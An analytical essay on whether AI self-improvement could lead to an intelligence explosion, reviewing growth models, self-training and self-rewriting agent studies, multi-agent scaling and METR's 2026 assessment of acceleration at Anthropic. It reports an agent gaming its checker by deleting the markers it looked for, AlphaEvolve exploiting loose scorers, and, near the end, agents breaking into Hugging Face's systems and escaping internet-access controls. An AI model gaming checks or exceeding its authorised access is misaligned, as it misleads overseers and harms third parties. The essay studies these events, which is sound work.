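With k set to 1, the solution for large T is roughly I = T log T, because the two sides of the equation then nearly match. T log T grows at a rate of log T + 1, and its logarithm is log T plus the much smaller log log T.

Suppose a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows without limit but does not explode. If the machine gains one point a month at an intelligence of 10, it gains only six points a month at one million. It takes about 33 years to get from 10 to 1,000, and about 15,000 years to get from 10 to one million.

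Felten's assumption corresponds to an exponent r barely above zero in the growth equation. If research could be divided perfectly among workers, this would require β, the measure of how much harder ideas become to find, to be about 2. That is between Bloom and colleagues' estimates of 0.2 for computer chips and more than 3 for the American economy, so the assumption is not extreme.

Chess may not be the right guide. A straight line in Elo still means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The equation depends on how much faster a better designer works, which chess ratings don't measure. People also supplied all the improvements, so the graph doesn't describe a feedback loop.

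Chess is also unusually hard to get better at by computing more, because looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, even after good programs discard most of them. Designers can often avoid this kind of search by finding a different method, and unlike chess players, they can change the problem. Felten, who has studied complexity theory, finds it "very plausible" that machine design has the same diminishing returns as chess, though he grants that nobody knows for sure. His argument is a good enough reason to drop the word "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that growth would be slow.

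### Language models that learn from their own output

A language model can write its own training material, which would remove one limit on its growth if the material were good enough. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried this in *STaR*, using a fairly small model. The model answered common-sense questions and wrote out its reasoning. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and let it try to explain it. They then trained the model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and repeated the process until its score stopped rising. It eventually answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% when they trained it on the answers alone.

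Later studies also found that improvement stopped early. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a Google DeepMind team led by Avi Singh trained models on their own correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. On the programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse on problems it had not trained on. *Mind the Gap*, by Yuda Song and colleagues (2024), explains why. A model can improve itself by choosing among its own answers only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Song's team found that this advantage nearly disappeared after two or three rounds, when the model was already producing the answers it would have chosen.

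In R-Zero, a system from 2025, the model also sets its own questions. One copy writes problems that are as hard as the other can manage, and the other learns to solve them. Since nobody supplies the right answers, the system treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. Scores in mathematics rose at first. But as the problems got harder, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, and performance eventually declined.

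The result is worse without any checking. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a small language model deteriorated when they repeatedly trained it on text written by an earlier version, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Whatever is rare disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and each model learns only from 1,000 words written by the previous one. The chance that the word never appears in that sample is about 37%, and if it is missing, the next model cannot learn it. Over generations, more and more rare words disappear this way, and later models assign high probability to an ever smaller part of the language.

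Keeping the original data prevents most of this. Shumailov's team found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data in every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), added each generation's text to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical version of the problem, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every time, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in the same year that using a checker to discard bad output can also prevent collapse, even when the checker makes some mistakes.

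Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are plausibly already producing better training data for their successors, because models that reason at length before answering can write better answers than they would give immediately. Song's team measured this advantage, and extra computing time can renew it for a while. Where a program can also run the code or check the proof, training does not have to depend on the model's own assessment of its answers.

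### Telling better from worse

A program that improves itself must decide which changes to keep, and the accuracy of those decisions matters more as it improves. Suppose half of the changes it tries are good, and its checker accepts 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 changes, it keeps 45 good ones and 10 bad ones. Later, once it has made the easy improvements, perhaps only one change in ten is good. The same checker now keeps 9 good changes and 18 bad ones. If good and bad changes are about equally large, the program gets worse even though it is still finding some improvements.

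The program's real ability would level off and fall, and an observer might mistake this for the program's limit. But with a checker that accepted only 1% of bad changes, the program would keep 9 good changes and about one bad one, and would go on improving. The checker's accuracy explains much of the difference between AlphaZero and R-Zero. AlphaZero improved for hundreds of thousands of steps because the rules of chess always determine the winner correctly, while R-Zero's answers became less reliable after a few rounds.

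The measure may also stop matching what people want. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. AI research has many quick tests, such as how well a model predicts text, but there are few for political judgement or scientific taste, so a loop that improves test scores could fail to improve these abilities as much.

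### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, tests its changes instead. It begins with one coding agent, a language model in a simple scaffold. The agent edits the scaffold's code to produce a new agent, which then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system stores the working agents in an archive and picks one to modify next, usually but not always a good one.

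The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and they learned to try several solutions and compare them.

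Two comparisons show that the design mattered. When Zhang's team always modified the newest agent and kept no archive, the score reached only about 23%. When the original agent wrote all the changes, the score reached about 39%. The gap between that and the full system's 50% is some evidence of improvement that builds on itself, because better coding agents were better at improving coding agents.

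The language model, the tasks and the rules for choosing agents stayed fixed. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best score rose in steps with flat stretches between them, and 80 rounds are too few to show where it would have stopped rising. Newer models soon raised the score more than the rewriting had. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 80% of SWE-bench's verified tasks in a simple scaffold. This fits Ord's view that redesigning a scaffold won't lead to a takeoff while the model inside it stays the same.

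The system also exploited flaws in its scoring, as Eurisko had. In one experiment, Zhang's team asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

Later work has tried to choose better parents and to let the system change more of itself. Schmidhuber and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) rates an agent by the results of its whole line of descent, because the agent's own score is a rather poor guide to how good its descendants will be. *Hyperagents* (2026), also led by Zhang, lets the system rewrite the procedure that produces the changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. That makes it closer to Good's idea. Some of the improvements carried over from one field to another, but the underlying language model still did not change.

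AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on other programs rather than itself. People supply a program and a scorer. Language models suggest changes, the scorer rates each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

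| AlphaEvolve's task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models | – | 23% faster |
| Total time to train Gemini | – | 1% shorter |

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so the last two rows describe a real loop of self-improvement, though a very weak one. Halving Gemini's training time would take about 69 successive 1% reductions. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. Some of those answers are probably the best possible, in which case no search can improve on them.

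The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues then used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They found that it was very good at exploiting loose scorers, for example through rounding errors, so they had to write stricter ones.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) measured how quickly newer agents' progress slows on tasks with a scorer. Four agents worked separately on each task. In the second half of their budget, they raised their mean best score on a programming contest problem by only 1.2% and cut the running time of a piece of processor code by only 2.4%. Letting the agents communicate did not prevent the plateau. Having them discard their old sessions and start afresh helped, which suggests that they were stuck on stale approaches and had not run out of possible improvements.

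### Running many agents at once

A laboratory can run more copies of a program instead of improving it. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that it is almost certainly wrong to picture a singularity as a single mind improving itself. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents, running for 88 hours, had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

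In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that adding agents mainly speeds up work and does much less to help solve harder problems. He compares published experiments with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's illustration assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to returns that are logarithmic, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, or weaker.

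The test of Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic published in September 2026 supports him. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the use of many agents deserved less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI had not paid to test this.

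*Agensh* (2026) used larger numbers of agents. The agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, had six hours to reproduce complex programs, and automatic tests measured how much of each copy worked.

| Agents | Tests passed, mean of five tasks | Gain per doubling of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | – |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.5 points |
| 32 | 26.5% | 2.9 points |
| 128 | 28.8% | 1.1 points |

*Agensh* presents this as evidence that adding agents keeps improving the work. On one task, a program that converts documents between formats, 128 agents passed 17 percentage points more tests than one agent did, and 1,024 agents added another four. The average gain per doubling of agents fell from 2.4 points up to 128 agents to 1.4 points beyond that. Five tasks are too few to establish how the gains change as more agents are added.

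Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. The effect is named after an engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull together. In some cases, the effective number of independent agents cannot exceed a fixed limit, however large the team. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth about 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth about 4.8, and no number is worth more than five.

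Teams of agents can do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a Google study, found that coordination helped a great deal on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but hurt performance on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Coordination also helped less as the single agent got better. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes an experiment by NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw part of a flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best, while larger groups split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

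Other results are harder to explain as just a gain in speed. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. Agents that exchanged messages solved 3.3 to 3.6 times as many games as the same number working alone. In one game, teams succeeded in 65% of runs, while single agents never did. Five communicating agents also beat one agent with five times the budget, but they did worse than a single agent when they had to share its normal budget. The gains came from a handful of games, and the model was fairly weak, solving less than 1% of games on its own.

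*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a similar advantage on 12 tasks, from writing processor code to formal mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours and a scorer it could use at any time. Teams of ten scored higher than ten separate agents, kept improving longer, and gained more from each added agent.

Many comparisons of this kind give the team more total computation. Epoch AI's *Why Future AI Agents Will Be Trained to Work Together* attributes many of the reported gains to the extra text that teams generate while working. Checking the work also seems to matter. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and could check their versions against the originals. Their scores depended more on how often they checked than on how many agents took part.

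### How far the parallel results extend

Naam admits that he has less data than he would like and that his conclusion will need updating. His charts extend results from about 100 agents to a billion, far beyond the data. The models are also changing. According to Brown, earlier models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in groups. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues more generally that a test shows only what the models of that date could do. For instance, the best score on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

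The ability Naam measures also differs from the one a self-improvement loop needs. If agents can run experiments sooner, the next model arrives sooner, even if the agents are no cleverer. Brown thinks AI research could speed up threefold, but not a hundredfold any time soon.

A team's speed grows with its size raised to the power λ, which accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams. At those values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) found a smaller benefit on a planning task, where six agents searched about twice as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. A better rule for combining their proposals cut the team's time by about 30%. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay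 a technological singularity* adds that there may be a limit to how much effort research can use at once, however many agents are available. Amdahl's law is one reason to expect such a limit.

Whether returns follow a power law or a logarithm makes a large difference. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI researchers, each doubling of software efficiency doubles their number, and each doubling takes 15% more research than the one before, as with computer chips. Under a power law with λ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last, so the loop accelerates. If research speed instead rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the 11th doubling takes twice as long as the first, and the 21st takes more than five times as long. It is still hard to tell which pattern holds, because most experiments test only a few team sizes and each uses a different scale.

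## What AI development up to 2026 shows

AI companies run a far larger version of these loops. Their models write much of the code for the next models, while people still choose the goals and judge most of the results. Several well-informed people said in 2024 and 2025 that AI progress was levelling off, so the first question is whether AI has kept improving, and the second is how strong the loop is.

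### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same week Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

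The table shows what happened next on four measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games with undisclosed rules.

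| Measure | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3 h 34 min (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

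Some of these comparisons are inexact. Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43, and METR corrected its figures in March, which lowered them by up to 20% for recent models. The gains are far too large for either change to explain. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

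Sutskever's remark was about pretraining and may well have been right. Much of the later improvement came from reasoning training, in which a model practises long chains of reasoning on problems with checkable answers. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. So the best-known reports of a plateau came at about the time that progress sped up. People took diminishing returns from pretraining as evidence that the whole field was slowing.

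### Flat lines that belong to the tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer show much improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 why this keeps happening. Models master a new test so quickly that somebody has to write a harder one, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old. METR tried to get round the problem by combining three sets of tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to a full working day, and rating every task by that time. This worked for about a year, but METR now regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because too few of its present tasks are long enough.

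A different problem with ARC-AGI-3 is that a model's score can depend heavily on the software it runs in. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% on the same day in software with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The test is nearly saturated if models may use the second kind of software, but has plenty of room left if they may not.

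Progress can also look flat because of the success threshold chosen. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest it had recorded. But the horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone using the 80% threshold could have reported a plateau that December. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours.

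### Steady progress at a rising price

The complaint behind many reports of a plateau is that each improvement costs much more than the last. That is true, and researchers have known it for years. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann measured how well language models of many sizes predicted text. If developers divide their computing power C sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the result is roughly

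error = E + k / C^0.18

Here k is a constant, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent follows from a 2024 re-analysis of the DeepMind data, in which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected some of the original figures.

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the removable part of the error by about a third. If it starts at 100, it falls to 66, then 44, then 29 as computing power rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. Each halving of the removable error takes about 50 times as much computing power.

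Progress can still be steady. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the removable error falls by a third every year. If the growth slowed to threefold a year, the error would fall by only 18% a year. Progress would then have slowed because investors had stopped funding growth in compute at the old rate, not because the models had reached a limit.

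The formula does include a limit, since no model's error can fall below E. But E limits only the prediction of text, and researchers can't reliably predict from small changes in that error how well a model will do a task. Reasoning training also improves models in ways the formula doesn't describe.

### METR's months inside Anthropic

Progress has continued, and on Epoch AI's index it has been faster since 2024 than before. It is harder to tell whether AI is responsible for any of that, because AI companies hold the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October, interviewing about 15 people and reviewing internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

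The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which excluded the newest models.

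METR then gives a looser judgement based on everything its staff saw. Most staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attribute roughly 80% of the present acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI use alone raised it from 1 to about 1.7.

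The ratio depends heavily on the earlier pace. If Anthropic's scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. But if 10 was unusually low and a normal year would have brought 13, the ratio would be less than 1.5. METR lists a possible slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high, along with the index's bias towards tasks with checkable answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

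Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's account, had several plausible interpretations.

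### What staff reports and lines of code add

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the test scores suggest. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treats this as very weak evidence. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI than on tasks without it, but believed AI had made them 20% faster. People are probably no better at judging their own speed-up now, even though the tools have improved enormously.

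A wider METR survey from May 2026 produced lower estimates. The median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded, and its speed by a factor of 3. The gap may arise because people often use a faster tool on work they would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and that part becomes eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, she finishes the same work only about 1.8 times as fast. She can gain more by switching to projects that need a lot of code.

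Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure and found that all of them imply researchers became more than twice as productive. This result depends heavily on his assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, even though AI models tend to write long-winded code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

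### Other explanations for the jump

Nostalgebraist offers the best rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. If so, the same discovery sped up each company once, and the frontier as a whole hasn't sped up twice.

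Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. They disagree mostly about what has happened since. A new training method should produce one jump, followed by a straight line at the steeper slope. nostalgebraist sees this pattern in the sparse public data. If AI is speeding up research and keeps getting better at it, the line should keep getting steeper. METR saw some evidence that growth rates had risen further in recent months, but a few months of scores from a handful of models aren't enough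 to distinguish a gentle curve from a straight line, though another year of data probably would be.

I find it hard to dismiss either account. They may both be true of different months.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness. According to Naam, models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research tasks in Anthropic's data but complete none autonomously.

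Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a share that rises from 1% to 26% in six months can't go past 100%, and its growth may slow long before that if the remaining tasks are the hard ones. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done.

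Anthropic's public position in August 2026 was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The disagreement over whether the pace had doubled was therefore smaller than the headlines suggested, and well within any party's margin of error.

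It mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review, from May 2026, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case. One complaint was that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

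### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

A company can benefit greatly from AI assistance without having a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement. In a September 2026 guest essay for the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could well be wrong.

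A simple model of feedback illustrates what such a number means. Suppose AI gets 10% better, and the improved AI then produces a further gain of 2%, which leads to another 0.4%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and total 12.5%. If the feedback were five times stronger, each gain of 10% would lead to another of 10%, and the process would never die out. With feedback a tenth as strong as that, the original 10% would become about 11.1%.

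Naam's case rests partly on diminishing returns to extra research effort, including the weak returns to large teams of agents, and partly on figures that OpenAI published about its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a five-hour project consisted of 20 such tasks, and any one failure ruined it, the models would complete it about 5% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but it shows why reliability matters so much to a loop without people in it.

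The 80% time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was close to the average. In a November essay using newer data, Naam estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

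This is some of the most useful published evidence on the subject, and it should make people more careful with METR's chart. But I don't think it supports everything Naam concludes from it. METR times its tasks with skilled people who are new to the problem, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and METR has estimated that this alone can make up to a tenfold difference. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, so the success rate can stay flat while the models get better, just as a surgeon's results may not improve if she keeps taking on sicker patients.

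His threshold also depends on the scale used to measure ability, just as a chess program's progress looks different in Elo points and in odds. In the slowing loop from the growth equation, ability rises by more each year, but its logarithm rises by less, and the logarithm is closer to what the Epoch index and the usual horizon charts show. Anyone who says a loop is several times too weak has to specify which quantity is supposed to keep rising at a steady rate, and people who disagree about intelligence explosions often have different quantities in mind.

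METR's ratio has this problem too. It gives a point near the top of the index the same weight as one lower down, though nobody knows whether the two represent the same amount of research.

METR's assessment came out after Naam's September essay and is the most serious evidence against it. If AI really raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of 1.7 while people still made the important decisions, the loop is not negligible. But Anthropic's chips, staff and spending were growing too. Testing whether the loop sustains itself would require holding those fixed and seeing whether progress kept its pace, which no company has a commercial reason to do.

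### Computing power for experiments

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better models supply more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. The second stage may be the weak point, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

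How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two contribute equally at first, and a laboratory then gets 100 times as much labour with the same chips. If the elasticity is 2, its research output rises about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of additional labour could make it more than double.

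Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the paper that gave the conditions for an explosion driven by software alone. They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning that labour easily replaces computing power. Their other model assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, and so need more computing power as models grow. It gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

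Those two answers are very different, even though they come from the same data. Which one is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a question Forethought also raised.

Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic already rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, since extra labour evidently helped. I agree that an elasticity of zero is now hard to defend, but 0.5 is still compatible with METR's findings. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.5 would have allowed a nearly twofold speed-up and then almost nothing more. Davidson thinks a bottleneck that appears later was always the most plausible kind.

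He adds that anyone who doubts that AI contributed to the speed-up should conclude that progress has become easier, since something must explain the faster pace. That conclusion holds if the easier progress lasts. But if reasoning training was a single lucky find, we can infer little from it about the next one.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. The material that Anthropic removed includes most of the supporting analysis.

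### Data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (short words or parts of words) of public text good enough for training. They expected developers to have used nearly all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A company that trained on 15 trillion tokens and tripled the amount each year would reach 300 trillion in less than three years.

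Running out of human text would have seriously limited the methods of 2022. It matters less now that models learn from problems with checkable answers, which a computer can generate in any quantity. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a program can check answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, and he thinks this has begun. In other fields, more computer-generated practice may not help much, for the same reasons that R-Zero's scores declined.

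The shortage of data could therefore make some abilities plateau while others keep improving. AI research needs both kinds of ability, since it involves making code run faster, which a program can check, and choosing research questions worth asking, which no program can check.

### Research judgement

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the work was unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

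Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a machine harshly when it works on their own question. But OpenAI's figures fit the pattern. When its models succeeded at research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed human help more than half of the time. Engineering seems to have become much easier to automate than deciding what to do next or noticing that a result is not worth much.

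This could be the remaining 5% in Amdahl's law, the part that limits everything else, or just the part that AI learns last. Models newer than Opus 4.8 have appeared since July, but nobody has yet published results for them on the same test. Judgement is harder to train than coding because feedback is slow and disputed, although a company with records of thousands of past experiments could train on those.

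Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that several of these frictions together make AI self-improvement "lossy". He accepts that models now help to build their successors. But he argues that automated research optimises narrow targets well, while those gains carry over only partly to the whole system. Adding more agents brings more repetition. Chips stay scarce, and people in a large company still have to agree on who gets them. Lambert expects each round of improvement to lose more of its potential gain as the systems become more complicated, so that progress remains fast without taking off.

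Lambert's argument resembles Allen's complexity brake, and it carries more weight because he trains language models, but he does not measure the losses. If they grow as quickly as AI's contribution, the pace stays about the same, which is close to what Lambert predicts. Taken at face value, METR's estimate suggests that the losses at Anthropic were growing more slowly than AI's contribution in 2026. But if nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the jump, the estimate is not evidence against Lambert.

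### Pauses that people chose

Companies also deliberately halted progress a few times in 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past the controls on its internet access, and OpenAI halted other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

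These are not limits on ability but what Chalmers called manifestation obstacles, which keep a possible improvement from happening. OpenAI, for example, had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it held the model back because it couldn't rely on its behaviour. Such obstacles can last a long time if enough companies and governments agree, though in 2026 they mostly lasted weeks. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, METR was working inside the company and measuring progress at about twice the earlier pace.

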